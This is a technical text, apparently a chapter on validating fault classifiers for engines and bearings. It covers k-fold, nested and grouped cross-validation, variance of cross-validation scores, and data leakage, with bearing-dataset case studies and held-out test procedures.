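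The example is simpler than real service. Every fault appeared suddenly and stayed the same size, all three types were equally common, and no engine had two faults. The volumes also depend on the longest delay the user accepts and how strongly they favour early detection. Simon used a logarithmic latency scale, which gives the first few flights more weight. Like the area under an ordinary ROC curve, each volume averages over false-alarm rates that no airline would tolerate, so a method with a larger volume can still be worse at the threshold the airline would use.

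## K-fold cross-validation

The rates in a confusion matrix mean little if the classifier was trained on the test recordings, because a model can score well on its training data by memorising it. Engineers with plenty of data can set a fifth of it aside for testing. With only 50 faulty engines, though, that leaves 10 for measuring the detection rate and 40 for training. K-fold cross-validation uses every recording for both training and testing, but never for both with the same model. Engineers use it during development to estimate how well a classifier will perform on new engines and to choose among candidate designs.

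### The procedure

1. Shuffle the *n* examples and divide them into *k* equal parts, the folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train a model on the other *k* − 1.
3. Let that model label the fold set aside, and compare its labels with the true ones.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every other fold, training a new model from scratch each time.
5. Average the *k* scores.

Each example ends up with exactly one label, from a model that did not train on it. As a formula, the cross-validation error is

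CV = (1/*k*) Σⱼ [ (1/*m*) Σᵢ *L*(*f*ⱼ(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) ]

where the inner sum runs over the *m* = *n*/*k* examples in fold *j*, *f*ⱼ is the model trained without that fold, *x*ᵢ is the sensor data of example *i* and *y*ᵢ its true label. The loss *L* is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, so CV is an error rate and the accuracy is 1 − CV.

Suppose engineers have 200 recordings, one from each of 200 engines, and 50 of the engines are faulty. With five folds, each model trains on 160 recordings and labels the other 40. The results might look like this:

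| Fold tested | Missed faults (of 10) | False alarms (of 30) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 92.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 90.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 85.0% |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All | 10 of 50 | 10 of 150 | 90.0% |

The mean accuracy is 90 percent, so CV is 0.10. Pooling the counts from the five folds gives one confusion matrix for all 200 engines, with a detection rate of 80 percent and a false-alarm rate of 6.7 percent. Averaging over folds gives the same accuracy as pooling here, but the two methods can give different values for other scores. The precision of the pooled matrix is 80 percent, while the mean of the five precisions is 81.1 percent, because the number of alarms differs from fold to fold. Precision is undefined for a fold without alarms, which is a good reason to pool the counts when faults are rare.

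The example has one recording per engine. If each engine supplied many windows, all the windows from one engine would have to go into the same fold, which Vieira and colleagues call group cross-validation.

### Stratified, repeated and leave-one-out versions

Random folds can divide rare faults very unevenly. If only 5 of the 200 engines were faulty, there would be a 96 percent chance that at least one of the five folds contained no fault. Stratified cross-validation avoids this by dividing the healthy engines and each type of fault among the folds separately, so that every fold has roughly the same mix. It needs at least as many examples of each type of fault as there are folds. In *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026), the five-fold procedure required at least five faulty examples.

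The score also depends on how the data are shuffled. Repeated cross-validation runs the procedure several times with different shuffles and averages the results. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, separate the variance due to the particular data sample from the variance due to dividing it randomly into folds. Repetition reduces only the variance from the random division, so ten repeats on the same 50 faulty engines give a steadier score but do not reduce the uncertainty from having only those 50.

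Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured how much extra splits help. They studied a variant that draws a fresh random training and test set each time instead of rotating through fixed folds. With *s* splits, the variance of the average score is

Var = *v*/*s* + (*s* − 1)*τ*/*s*

where *v* is the variance of the score from a single split and *τ* is the covariance between the scores from two splits. However many splits engineers run, the variance stays above *τ*, because every split draws on the same finite data set. A common approximation sets *τ* to the test fraction times *v*. With 20 percent of the data in each test set, five splits would then reduce the variance to 0.36*v* and 20 splits to 0.24*v*, close to the floor of 0.2*v*. In the experiments, the benefit lasted longer than this. On real data, 20 splits gave a score as steady as a single test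 on up to 11 times as much test data. That comparison counts only the noise from finite test sets and leaves out the differences between models trained on different data.

Leave-one-out cross-validation sets *k* equal to *n*, so each test fold is a single example. When each machine supplies many windows, the equivalent is to leave out a whole machine or flight. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) describes such a test on 18 drone flights, training on 17 and testing on one in each round. A neural network did worse than every other method, probably because it had only about 800 training windows per round. The confidence intervals were wide.

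Leave-one-out is unsuitable for estimating the area under the ROC curve, which is calculated by comparing the scores of faulty and healthy cases. Models from different rounds may score cases on different scales, so ordinary cross-validation compares only cases in the same fold, and leave-one-out puts only one case in each fold. Engineers can instead leave out one faulty and one healthy engine at a time, but this would require training 7,500 models in the example.

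### Choosing k

The choice of *k* sets the size of the training sets and the number of models to train. For the 200 engines:

| *k* | Models to train | Engines in each training set | Overlap between two training sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 100 | 0% |
| 5 | 5 | 160 | 75% |
| 10 | 10 | 180 | 89% |
| 200 (leave-one-out) | 200 | 199 | 99.5% |

A small *k* makes the score pessimistic because each model trains on less of the data, and a model trained on 100 engines usually does worse than one trained on 200. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, call the bias slight. Simulations by Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, mostly support this. In one simulation with 200 examples, ten-fold cross-validation gave an average error of 26.7 percent when the true average was 25.6 percent. In a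 regression problem with only 50 examples, the estimate was about 10 percent too high.

The variance of the score gives little reason to prefer one *k* over another. O'Connell and Speiser proved that, to a first approximation, the variance does not depend on *k*, and that under reasonable conditions it is smallest for leave-one-out. Leave-one-out usually takes too long for large networks. Stratified ten-fold cross-validation, which Kohavi recommended in 1995, remains a common default.

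Some engineers use fewer folds. *Multi-Class Electrical and Mechanical Fault Classification Using Random Convolutional Kernels* (2026) uses two folds, repeated five times, to test on as much unseen data as possible, but each model then learns from only half the data. For a fault classifier, the number of faulty machines often determines the number of folds. If only eight engines had a certain fault, ten stratified folds are impossible, and even eight folds put only one such engine in each test set.

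### What the average score estimates

Engineers normally discard the *k* models after scoring them and train a final model on all *n* examples. The cross-validation score estimates how well this final model will perform, based on how the *k* similar models did. The final model itself is untested, and no data remain to test it on unless the engineers kept a separate test set.

Bates and colleagues examined whether a cross-validation score estimates the error of the final model or the average error of all the models that the same training method would produce from different data sets of the same size. They proved that, for ordinary linear regression, it estimates the average more accurately. In this setting, with the input data held fixed, the score is statistically independent of the final model's own error. If two teams measured the same inputs but with different random noise in the outputs,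 the first team's score would be as good a guide to the second team's final model as to its own.

The proof covers only linear regression. In simulations with logistic regression, a simple classifier, the score correlated weakly with the final model's own error and was again slightly closer to the average error of models trained the same way. The difference between the two errors shrinks when there are many examples for each parameter of the model. The difference matters for engines because an airline will use one particular trained model. If chance has made that model worse than its training method usually produces, the cross-validation score may not reveal it.

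### Why the spread across folds is a poor error bar

The fold accuracies in the example range from 85 to 97.5 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 2.4 points. Researchers often report a figure like this as the uncertainty, but the calculation assumes that the five results are independent. Any two of the five models share three quarters of their training data, and each test fold is also training data for the other four models, so one unusual engine affects all five results.

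Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, showed that the true variance has three parts:

Var(CV) = σ²/*n* + (*m* − 1)ω/*n* + (*n* − *m*)γ/*n*

Here σ² is the variance of the error on one example. ω is the covariance between errors on two examples in the same fold, which are tested on the same model, and γ is the covariance between errors on examples in different folds, whose models share training data. Treating all *n* errors as independent leaves only the σ²/*n* term. Since ω and γ are usually positive, the resulting error bar is too short.

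Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula can repair this for every possible data distribution. They first showed that an unbiased estimator would have to consist of products of pairs of errors. The expected value of any such estimator has the form

*a*(σ² + μ²) + *b*(ω + μ²) + *c*(γ + μ²)

where μ is the mean error and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights. To equal the true variance, the weights must be 1/*n*, (*m* − 1)/*n* and (*n* − *m*)/*n*, which add up to 1. But the true variance does not contain μ², so the weights must also add up to 0. Both cannot hold. Reshuffling and repeating does not help, because it produces no new independent data, and leave-one-out has the same problem.

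The size of the error depends on the problem. When Bengio and Grandvalet fitted a regression with 30 input variables, γ mattered mainly in small samples. After they added outliers, it contributed about as much as σ² even in large ones. When Bates and colleagues simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features each, intervals that should have missed the true error 10 percent of the time missed it 31 percent of the time. The intervals would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to miss it only 10 percent of the time. Fault data can be similar, with few faulty engines and hundreds of features.

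Bates and colleagues also propose a better interval. Their method sets a fold aside, cross-validates on the rest, compares the result with the error on that fold, and repeats this over many random splits. It brought the miss rates much closer to 10 percent but took about 1,000 times as many model fits. In *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation* (2025), however, a nested variance estimator was sometimes far too high and sometimes far too low. *Constructing Confidence Intervals for 'the' Generalization Error* (2024) notes that few theoretical results exist for comparing such methods. Most of this theory also assumes independent examples, but windows from one engine are not independent. The safest course is to publish every fold's result with the number of separate faulty engines it is based on, and to treat any "±" as a lower limit on the uncertainty.

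### Choosing the best of many models

Suppose engineers try 20 versions of a classifier on the 200 recordings, and every version has a true accuracy of 90 percent. Each measured accuracy will differ from 90 percent by chance, with a standard error of about 2 points. If the scores were independent, the highest of the 20 would be about 94 percent on average. Real versions make many of the same mistakes on the same engines, so the highest score will be closer to 90 percent, but it will still overstate that version's true accuracy.

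Cawley and Talbot measured the effect on 13 benchmark data sets. They tuned two settings of a classifier, either once on all the data before ten-fold cross-validation or separately inside each training set. Tuning on all the data gave a lower error every time, by between 0.02 and 1.19 percentage points. On one medical data set, the error appeared to be 3.7 percent instead of 4.3 percent. These gaps are often as large as the differences between competing algorithms.

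Heavy tuning can also make the classifier itself worse. Cawley and Talbot tuned models on 1,000 simulated data sets of 64 examples each. The cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error began to rise after 30 to 40 tuning steps because the settings had started to fit chance patterns in the sample.

Tuning and scoring on the same folds matters less to engineers who only want to pick an algorithm. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, compared algorithms on 115 data sets. This shortcut picked the same algorithm as the stricter nested procedure 71 percent of the time among three strong algorithms, and 62 percent among twelve. When the choices differed, the average loss was smaller than the error in the accuracy estimates. But the algorithms had at most three settings to tune, and Wainer and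 Cawley are less confident about deep networks, which have many more. Even if the choice is sound, the chosen algorithm's score may be inaccurate.

### Nested cross-validation

The stricter procedure, nested cross-validation, keeps tuning and scoring apart by running one cross-validation inside another. With five outer folds, three inner folds and 15 candidate settings, it works as follows:

1. Set one outer fold aside.
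2. Divide the remaining data into three inner folds.
3. Score all 15 settings by cross-validation on the inner folds, and pick the best.
4. Train a model with that setting on all the data outside the outer fold.
5. Score this model on the outer fold.
6. Repeat for the other four outer folds and average the five scores.

This takes 5 × (3 × 15 + 1) = 230 training runs. Each outer fold may select a different setting, so engineers build the final model by repeating the tuning on all the data and training with the winning setting. The nested score estimates how well this whole procedure works, including the tuning. Bates and colleagues also call their interval method "nested cross-validation", but it serves a different purpose.

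The same principle covers every decision made during training. Eve and colleagues count early stopping and the choice among saved versions of a network as part of the training procedure, and these steps are legitimate as long as they use only training data. *A Heterogeneous Long-Micro Scale Cascading Architecture for General Aviation Health Management* (2026), a study of 28,935 flights, uses a tenth of the training data in each round for validation, so that the outer fold plays no part in deciding when to stop.

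### Scaling, feature selection and oversampling

Before training, engineers often put all sensors on a common scale by subtracting each sensor's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. If they calculate the mean and standard deviation from all 200 recordings, the test fold influences the model's training inputs. The effect may be small in a large data set, but in a small one, an engine with extreme readings can shift both numbers noticeably. In the flight study, both numbers come from the training sets only. The study's pipeline also stretches or shrinks each flight to 2,048 time steps. Engineers can do that before splitting the data, because each flight's result depends on that flight alone.

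Feature selection can bias the score far more. Suppose engineers have 40 recordings and 361 features, the number of features Graves and colleagues extracted, and none of the features is related to the fault. About 18 of them will still appear related to it by chance at the usual 5 percent significance level. If the engineers pick those 18 using all the recordings, the accidental relationships will also hold in the test folds, and a useless classifier will score well. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* explains that cross-validation cannot measure the effect of selection done outside it. If the engineers instead select features within each training set, the accidental relationships will not hold in the test fold, and the classifier will score poorly.

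Oversampling adds copies or variations of rare faults so that the model does not learn to label everything "healthy". SMOTE, a common method, creates artificial faults by interpolating between a real fault and its nearest neighbours of the same type. If engineers apply it before splitting, some artificial faults in the training data will lie between a training fault and a test fault, so the model trains on data close to the test case. The test folds will also contain too many faults. In the example, increasing the share of faults from 25 to 50 percent would raise precision from 80 to 92 percent with no change in the classifier.

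*ERP-RiskBench* (2026), a study of financial risk, describes a procedure that also suits fault data. In each round, engineers fill in missing values, scale, select features and oversample, in that order, using only the training data. They then apply the same fill-in values, scaling constants and feature list to the test fold, but do not oversample it. Scaling should come before oversampling because SMOTE finds neighbours by distance, so the features with the largest numbers would otherwise dominate the choice. The bearing study *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (2026) reports that an earlier version of its pipeline had this problem until the researchers reversed the two steps.

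### Nested cross-validation on a real fault data set

In *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems*, Ombiro and Shibwabo (2026) applied these rules to compare seven classifiers on data from a solar plant where researchers had deliberately shaded the panels. The data had 20,800 rows of sensor readings but covered only 17 separate faults. They used five outer folds, kept each fault episode within a single fold, and repeated the procedure with three shuffles, for 15 outer tests. Within each outer training set, they fitted the scaling and SMOTE and tuned the classifiers with three inner folds and up to 15 candidate settings.

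The best classifier, a random forest, had an accuracy of 83.8 percent. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and about 0 for guessing, was 0.526, with a standard deviation of 0.416 across the 15 tests. The spread was wide because the classifier recognised nearly all the rows of most faults and almost none of the rows of four others. Each test fold held three or four faults, so the score for a fold depended mainly on whether it contained one of those four. Ombiro and Shibwabo warn that the 15 tests are not independent, because the three repeats reuse the same 17 faults. After they corrected for 21 comparisons between classifiers, only two differences in accuracy remained significant. SMOTE, which many engineers apply by default, lowered the correlation coefficient for six of the seven classifiers.

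Faults made up 32.7 percent of the selected rows but only 2.8 percent of the full record. At the same error rates, the random forest's precision would fall from about 85 percent on the selected rows to about 25 percent on the full record.

The researchers then checked what the classifiers might have learned. The healthy recordings covered a wider range of times of day than the faulty ones, and a model given only the clock time reached a coefficient of 0.44. A single voltage reached 0.72, more than any of the tuned models. Grouped, nested cross-validation could not expose this difference because it was present in every fold. The same problem could arise in engine tests if a team ran all its seeded faults on warm afternoons and its healthy baseline on cold mornings.

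## Leakage between training and test data

Ombiro and Shibwabo kept all the rows from each shading fault in the same fold. If they had shuffled the 20,800 rows instead, almost every test row would have had similar rows in the training set, recorded on the same panels during the same fault. The score would then have measured how well the classifiers had fitted those 17 faults. This is leakage, in which training and test data share information that will not be available in service, which raises the score. Scaling or selecting features before the split also causes leakage, but for fault classifiers the most damaging kind usually comes from putting recordings of one machine on both sides of the split.

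### Why neighbouring windows are near-copies

Developers usually cut a long recording into windows by sliding a frame along it. If the frame holds 30 readings and advances one reading at a time, consecutive windows share 29 readings. Even windows that do not overlap are alike, because the engine's wear, the offset of each sensor and the weather hardly change from one minute to the next. Two windows from one run can therefore resemble each other far more than windows from two engines with the same fault. *Description of Structural Biases and Associated Data in Sensor-Rich Environments* (2021), which covers body-worn sensors, calls the resulting inflation of test scores "neighborhood bias" and notes that researchers often disregard it.

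Suppose a test programme produces 20 runs of 1,000 samples, each on a different engine, with ten engines healthy and ten faulty. If a random fifth of the 20,000 samples is held out for testing, each run supplies about 200 of the 4,000 test samples, and its remaining samples, roughly 800, are in the training set. For a typical test sample, there is a 96 percent chance that at least one of its two immediate neighbours is in the training set. If whole runs are held out instead, the 4,000 test samples come from four runs, and the model trains only on the other 16.

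When the test set is a random fifth of the samples, the model can score well without learning anything about faults. Each run has a single label, so the rule "whatever looks like run 7 is faulty" gives the right answer for all of run 7's test samples, and a flexible model can easily store such a rule for each of the 20 runs. None of these rules will apply to a new engine in service. Repeating the test with new random folds does not reveal the problem, because samples from the same runs still appear in both the training and test data.

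In *Leakage-Robust Evaluation and Data-Scale Sensitivity of Attention-Enhanced Multi-Task Learning*, Shamim, Nuruzzaman and colleagues (2026) showed how much leakage can inflate accuracy. They trained one network design to identify the stage of a bearing's run to failure from a window of vibration data. Accuracy was 99.90 percent when they assigned overlapping windows to training and test sets at random, but 30 percent, about what guessing would give, when they assigned whole blocks of about 90 consecutive rows. The block split also changed the training data, so leakage may not account for the entire drop.

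### A score above the theoretical ceiling

Vieira and colleagues demonstrate the mechanism with synthetic data, so they can calculate the best possible accuracy. The data cover 48 bearings, half of them faulty, with 40 samples per bearing and 51 features per sample. Three features respond to the fault, with a mean of 0 in healthy bearings and 1.5 in faulty ones. The other 48 are identity marks, one for each bearing, with a base value of 8. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The identity marks stand out clearly from the noise, but they are useless for judging whether a new bearing is faulty.

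The best rule for new bearings is to average the three fault features and flag the bearing if the average exceeds 0.75, halfway between the two means. The average of three features has a standard deviation of 1/√3, so the accuracy is

Φ(0.75 × √3) = Φ(1.299) = 90.3%

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. No classifier can do better on new bearings in the long run. Yet when the test samples came from the training bearings, both of the classifiers in the experiment scored above 90.3 percent.

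The leaked test also favoured the wrong model. A logistic regression did better on it than a decision tree three levels deep, but the tree did better on unseen bearings whenever the training set contained at least four bearings. The logistic regression can give a weight to every identity mark at once, while the tree can use at most three features for any one sample and so cannot memorise many bearings.

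### The same network on seen and unseen bearings

Several researchers had already reported that accuracy on real bearings falls from nearly 100 percent to between 40 and 60 percent when the training and test sets contain different bearings. *Impact of Data Leakage in Vibration Signals Used for Bearing Fault Diagnosis* compares three ways of splitting data from McMaster and Paderborn universities and reports accuracy differences of more than 40 percent. However, a stricter split in these comparisons also removes bearings from the training set, and a model trained on fewer bearings would do worse anyway. Vieira and colleagues separated this effect from that of leakage by training a network once and changing only the test data.

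Their largest experiment used 17 bearings from Paderborn, six healthy and eleven with inner or outer ring damage from accelerated life tests. The data include 20 recordings of each bearing under each of four combinations of speed, torque and radial force. They trained the network on some of the bearings, three of the four conditions and 15 of the 20 recordings, leaving out the last quarter of each recording. They repeated this for 20 splits. The table gives the mean area under the ROC curve, on which random guessing scores 50 percent. The envelope spectrum in the last column is the frequency content of the signal's changing amplitude, which makes the regular impacts of a damaged bearing easier to find.

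| Test data | Raw time signal | Frequency spectrum | Envelope spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings absent from training | 54% | 61% | 77% |
| Training bearings under a new operating condition | 87% | 92% | 88% |
| Repeat recordings of training bearings under the same conditions | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| The unused last quarter of the training recordings | 99% | 100% | 100% |

With raw signals, the network could hardly distinguish damaged bearings from sound ones unless it had trained on those same bearings. Testing it on unseen repeat recordings of the training bearings raised its score by 44 points. Testing at a new speed and load removed only 12 of those points, so a split by operating condition, which many researchers regard as realistic, kept about three quarters of the inflation.

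Leakage also hid the benefit of the most useful design choice, which was to use the envelope spectrum instead of the raw signal. The envelope spectrum scored 23 points higher on unseen bearings, but the two were almost equal on repeat recordings. Scores on unseen bearings varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 points for raw signals, and all 20 splits reuse the same 17 bearings, so the very small p-values that Vieira and colleagues report overstate the certainty. A gap of 44 points is still unlikely to be due to chance.

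The inflation was smaller on a University of Ottawa data set of 20 bearings, each recorded when healthy, with a weak fault and with a strong fault. On unseen bearings, the network scored 87 percent with raw signals, 90 percent with frequency spectra and 87 percent with envelope spectra. The researchers then replaced some of the strong-fault test recordings with strong-fault recordings of the training bearings, which they had kept out of training. The scores rose to 90, 94 and 94 percent. On the unused last fifth of the training recordings, the network scored between 99.9 and 100 percent with all three inputs.

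The rise from known bearings is probably modest for two reasons. Only part of that test set came from the training bearings, and recognising an Ottawa bearing is not enough to determine its label, because the network was trained on the same bearing both healthy and faulty. Recognition does narrow the choice to healthy or one type of fault, since no bearing had more than one type.

The result was starkest on the most widely used bearing data, from Case Western Reserve University, where the network trained on only three recordings, one for each fault type. It scored between 99.8 and 100 percent on the same three bearings under other motor loads, but 63 to 64 percent on other bearings. Those bearings also had faults of a different size, which may explain part of the drop.

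Vieira and colleagues then examined the internal features that most influenced the network's decisions. Signals from one bearing produced nearly the same feature values under every load, while other bearings with the same fault type often produced different values. In a separate, leakage-free comparison on this data set, a random forest with hand-designed features scored 85 percent and the best network scored 75 percent. The researchers suspect that leaky tests explain some of deep learning's reputation in the field, because large models are better at memorising.

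### How common leaky splits are

To see whether practice had improved, Vieira and colleagues checked 18 papers from 2025 that apply machine learning to bearing faults. They drew ten at random from suitable papers in one journal, *Mechanical Systems and Signal Processing*, and collected eight from elsewhere. Eight papers split their data at random, nine split it by operating condition, usually load, and one did not describe its split. None reported keeping training and test bearings apart. Seventeen of the 18 reported scores above 97 percent, and five of those reported 100 percent.

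Earlier reviews found much the same. One review of papers from 2008 to 2020 judged that 40 of the 41 studies using the Case Western data had a design open to this bias. Another found that only six of 55 papers from 2020 to 2024 split their data rigorously. The sample of 18 is small, and a leaky test leaves open how well a method would work on a new bearing without proving that the method is poor.

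However, the original Paderborn study used different bearings for training and testing and reported 98.3 percent accuracy, and two later studies that seem to have done the same also reported high accuracy. Vieira and colleagues could not reproduce these results. Their scores may therefore reflect the networks they tried as much as the difficulty of the data, although that would not affect the gap between seen and unseen bearings for a given network.

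### Evidence from gas turbines

All of this evidence comes from bearings on laboratory rigs. No published study seems to have repeated the experiment on gas turbines by testing one trained model on both seen and unseen engines. The size of the effect could well differ, because the data are different. A vibration sensor on a bearing rig can take 64,000 readings a second, enough to record a detailed signature of one part, while a gas-path classifier usually gets a few slowly sampled measurements. Those measurements still reflect features of the individual engine, such as its wear and sensor offsets, so leakage should inflate the score here too. Leakage may look milder in a simulated fleet than in a real one, because simulated engines differ only in the ways the programmers included.

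Shamim and colleagues also tested their network on simulated C-MAPSS engines and report 84 percent accuracy with the block split, but they give no score for random windows. They call the split leakage-free because no reading appears on both sides. However, each block has about 150 rows and the average engine has 206, so a typical engine falls into at least two blocks, which can end up on opposite sides. Some of the 84 percent may therefore come from the network recognising individual engines. Studies on real hardware also use random folds, for example *On-board Fault Diagnosis of a Laboratory Mini SR-30 Gas Turbine Engine* (2021).

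The closest evidence from a real engine is *Contextual Normalization Applied to Aircraft Gas Turbine Engine Diagnosis* (1993), in which Turney and Halasz used 242 recordings of a single J85 military engine accelerating in a test cell, either healthy or with one of seven implanted faults. They rejected a random split because technicians need to recognise in winter a fault they have seen only in summer. Instead they trained on runs from October and tested on runs from the colder November, then swapped the two. Their best method classified 64.0 percent of cases correctly, compared with 32.2 percent for always answering "healthy".

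That method corrected every feature for the weather before classification. It subtracted the value expected from the healthy engine at the same temperature, pressure and humidity, then divided by the expected variation. In one comparison, the same type of classifier scored 53.4 percent with this method and 22.0 percent without any correction, on a scale adjusted for class size. Turney and Halasz point out that a random split might have hidden this advantage, because training and test runs would then have had similar weather. They did not publish a random-split score, so we don't know how far that score would have exceeded 64.0 percent. They also chose their settings using the scores on these same two months, so the 64.0 percent is probably somewhat too high.

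### Choosing what to hold out

To prevent leakage, anything that will be new to the classifier in service should appear in either the training data or the test data, but not both. What will be new depends on how the operator intends to use the classifier.

| What the test set holds out | What both sides still share | Question the score answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random windows | Recordings, engines and conditions | Can the model fill gaps in recordings it already has? |
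| Whole recordings | Engines, conditions and often the day | Will it recognise the same engine again in the same conditions? |
| An operating condition | Engines | Will it work on known engines at a new speed, load or altitude? |
| A later period | Engines | Will it keep working on the same engines next season? |
| Parts | The rest of the machine and its sensors | Will it work after a mechanic replaces the part? |
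| Engines | Engine type and operator | Will it work on another engine in the same fleet? |
| A fleet | Engine type | Will it work for another airline? |

When engineers split data by time, they should discard the windows that straddle the cut. With windows of 30 readings that advance one reading at a time, there are 29 of these. They should also train on the earlier period and test on the later one, as they would have to in service. *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (2026) compared random and chronological splits of readings taken once a second aboard a Canadian ship. The chronological split reversed the ranking of the two families of models. Every model's training and test scores were close under the random split, but those of the tree-based models were far apart under the chronological one. Close scores, which engineers often take as a sign that a model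 has not overfitted, are therefore weak evidence of that if the split was random.

Dividing data by engine is simple when each recording carries an engine number. Nie, Wang and Su (2026), in *Liquid Latent State Dynamics for Interpretable Turbofan Degradation Modeling*, put 70 percent of the C-MAPSS engines in the training set, 15 percent in the validation set and 15 percent in the test set, so that windows from one engine could not appear in more than one set. In airline data, a split by aircraft is safer than a split by engine, because the two engines of one aircraft fly through the same weather on the same flights. If a workshop has moved a turbine from one engine to another, recordings with that turbine should also stay in the same set.

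Records from industrial machines sometimes identify only the sensor and not the part it monitors. Vieira and colleagues suggest splitting such data by sensor. They warn that a sensor also picks up vibration from neighbouring bearings, so splitting by groups of nearby sensors or by whole machines is safer.

Validation data also has to be separated from training data by engine. In *Disentangling Slow and Fast Temporal Dynamics in Degradation Inference*, Zhao and Fink (2025) trained a model of engine wear on three simulated engines and tested it on a fourth. They used a random 20 percent of the training windows to decide when to stop training. Those windows closely resemble the ones the model trained on, so the validation score can keep improving while the model memorises its three engines. This does not inflate the test score, but it can produce a worse model. *A two-level machine learning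 framework for predictive maintenance* (2022) avoids the problem by keeping each machine's run whole in both the inner and outer loops of a nested cross-validation.

Splitting data by engine does not prevent leakage of information from the future. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) splits its data this way and learns each engine's normal behaviour from that engine's own early flights. This is legitimate, because an airline would have data from those flights. But the method defines "early" as the first fifth of the engine's life, and nobody knows how long an engine will last while it is still flying. The paper points out this flaw and proposes using a fixed number of flights in practice, but its published scores do not include that change.

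### The cost of a strict split

A strict split reduces the number of independent test cases to the number of engines. Suppose the classifier detects 8 of the 10 faulty engines in grouped cross-validation on the 20 runs. The 95 percent Wilson interval for the detection rate is 49 to 94 percent. Treating the 10,000 windows from those engines as independent would give 79 to 81 percent, the same false precision as in Baygin and colleagues' example with 10 participants.

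With very few groups, the test can become useless. Shamim and colleagues first cut their bearing run into only 16 blocks, and some test sets contained no examples of one or more classes. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 65 percent depending on the random seed used in training. With 44 smaller blocks, every class appeared in the test set, but accuracy still ranged from 20 to 60 percent. The leaky split on the same data gave 99.90 percent with a standard deviation of only 0.20, so choosing a test by its repeatability would favor the leaky split.

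Some data sets do not allow a strict split. The second set of drone recordings in *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* has a single healthy configuration, so the paper reports results only from within that set. The Case Western data are also limited, with only two healthy bearings, one at each end of the motor. Researchers who separated the faulty bearings often still used the same healthy ones for both training and testing. Vieira and colleagues avoided this by training on the healthy bearing at one end and testing on the one at the other.

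A strict split also makes the training data less varied. Vieira and colleagues tested the effect of this on the Ottawa bearings by training on one, two, three or four of the five bearings for each fault type. They adjusted the length of training so that every model processed the same number of samples. The score rose with the number of bearings, as it did on the three other data sets they used.

More recordings of the same bearings were a poor substitute for a wider variety of bearings and fault severities. The Paderborn training sets had 880 recordings but only seven faulty bearings, and the best network reached 80 percent on unseen bearings. The Ottawa training sets had 36 recordings, covering 24 combinations of bearing and fault severity, and the best network reached 93 percent. The comparison is only suggestive because the two sets differ in other ways too. At a threshold that caught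 90 percent of the outer-ring faults, the Paderborn network also flagged an average of 60 percent of the bearings without that fault.

Engineers with few faulty engines can keep more variety in the training data by holding out one engine for testing, training on the rest, and repeating this for each engine. They can then compare the results across engines to see whether the missed faults are spread evenly or are all of one type. Money for further testing is usually better spent on seeding a fault in another engine than on longer recordings of the same one.

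### A monitor for one known engine

Some engineers would defend the split by operating condition when a model will monitor only the machine it was trained on. A power station may want a monitor for one particular turbine, or an airline may train a separate model for each engine. Only the load and the weather will then change, so a test on the same machine under a new load seems to reproduce the conditions of use exactly. By this argument, the relevant Paderborn score is 87 percent, and the 54 percent on unseen bearings does not matter.

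The argument fails on the Paderborn data because each bearing has the same label throughout, so a network that links a bearing's signature to its label will do well under any load. The monitor must detect when a healthy machine becomes faulty, and a split by condition contains no such case. A network that has learned to associate a bearing's signature with the healthy label might still classify the bearing as healthy after it cracks.

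The defence is much stronger if the training data cover the known machine both healthy and with each of its possible faults. The J85 data meet this requirement because all eight classes come from one engine, so recognising the engine does not help to identify the class. The October and November test was therefore a fair test of a monitor for that engine. Few operators could repeat it, since they would have to seed every fault in the engine they want to monitor, and seeding the severe ones would be unsafe. The data would also become outdated after a repair, because the engine would have a new part that was not in the training data.

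An operator can use its knowledge of an engine more safely by training the model on that engine's healthy flights. To test this approach, the operator trains the model on the engine's early, healthy flights and on fault examples from other engines only, then tests it on all the engine's later flights. Recognising the engine makes a fault harder to detect, because every training example from that engine is healthy. Vieira and colleagues make the same point about bearings that are healthy in the training set and faulty in the test set, and regard this as a harder test, not as leakage. A good detection rate in this test is evidence that the monitor would catch the engine's first fault. The false-alarm rate applies only to engines whose early flights the model has trained on, so if an engine joins the fleet later, the operator needs to collect healthy flights from it and retrain the model before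 relying on that rate.

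## Held-out and blind test sets

Engineers use cross-validation and grouped splits during development. They look at the score, change the classifier and test again, so the final design depends partly on the data used to evaluate it. A held-out test, run once on the finished model, is meant to give a score free of this influence. The strength of its evidence depends on how strictly the engineers keep the test data separate from development and on how many independent cases the data contain.

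### Drawing the test set and freezing the model

A sound procedure has six steps:

1. Set a target, such as no more than one false alarm per 1,000 flights, and calculate how many engines the test needs to demonstrate it.
2. Pick engines at random from the fleet that will use the classifier, and move all their recordings to the test set before anyone plots the data.
3. Save the list of engine numbers and a checksum of the files, so that anyone can confirm later that the data are the same.
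4. Freeze everything that affects the output, including the scaling constants, the model's weights, the alarm threshold and any persistence rule.
5. Write down how to score awkward cases, such as a flight with a missing sensor or an engine with two faults.
6. Run the model once and publish the counts, whatever they are.

A purely random test set can leave out a rare fault. If ten engines in the fleet had a certain turbine fault and a fifth of all engines go into the test set, there is an 11 percent chance that it will include none of the ten. Engineers can avoid this by drawing separately from each fault type, then correcting the precision for the real prevalence.

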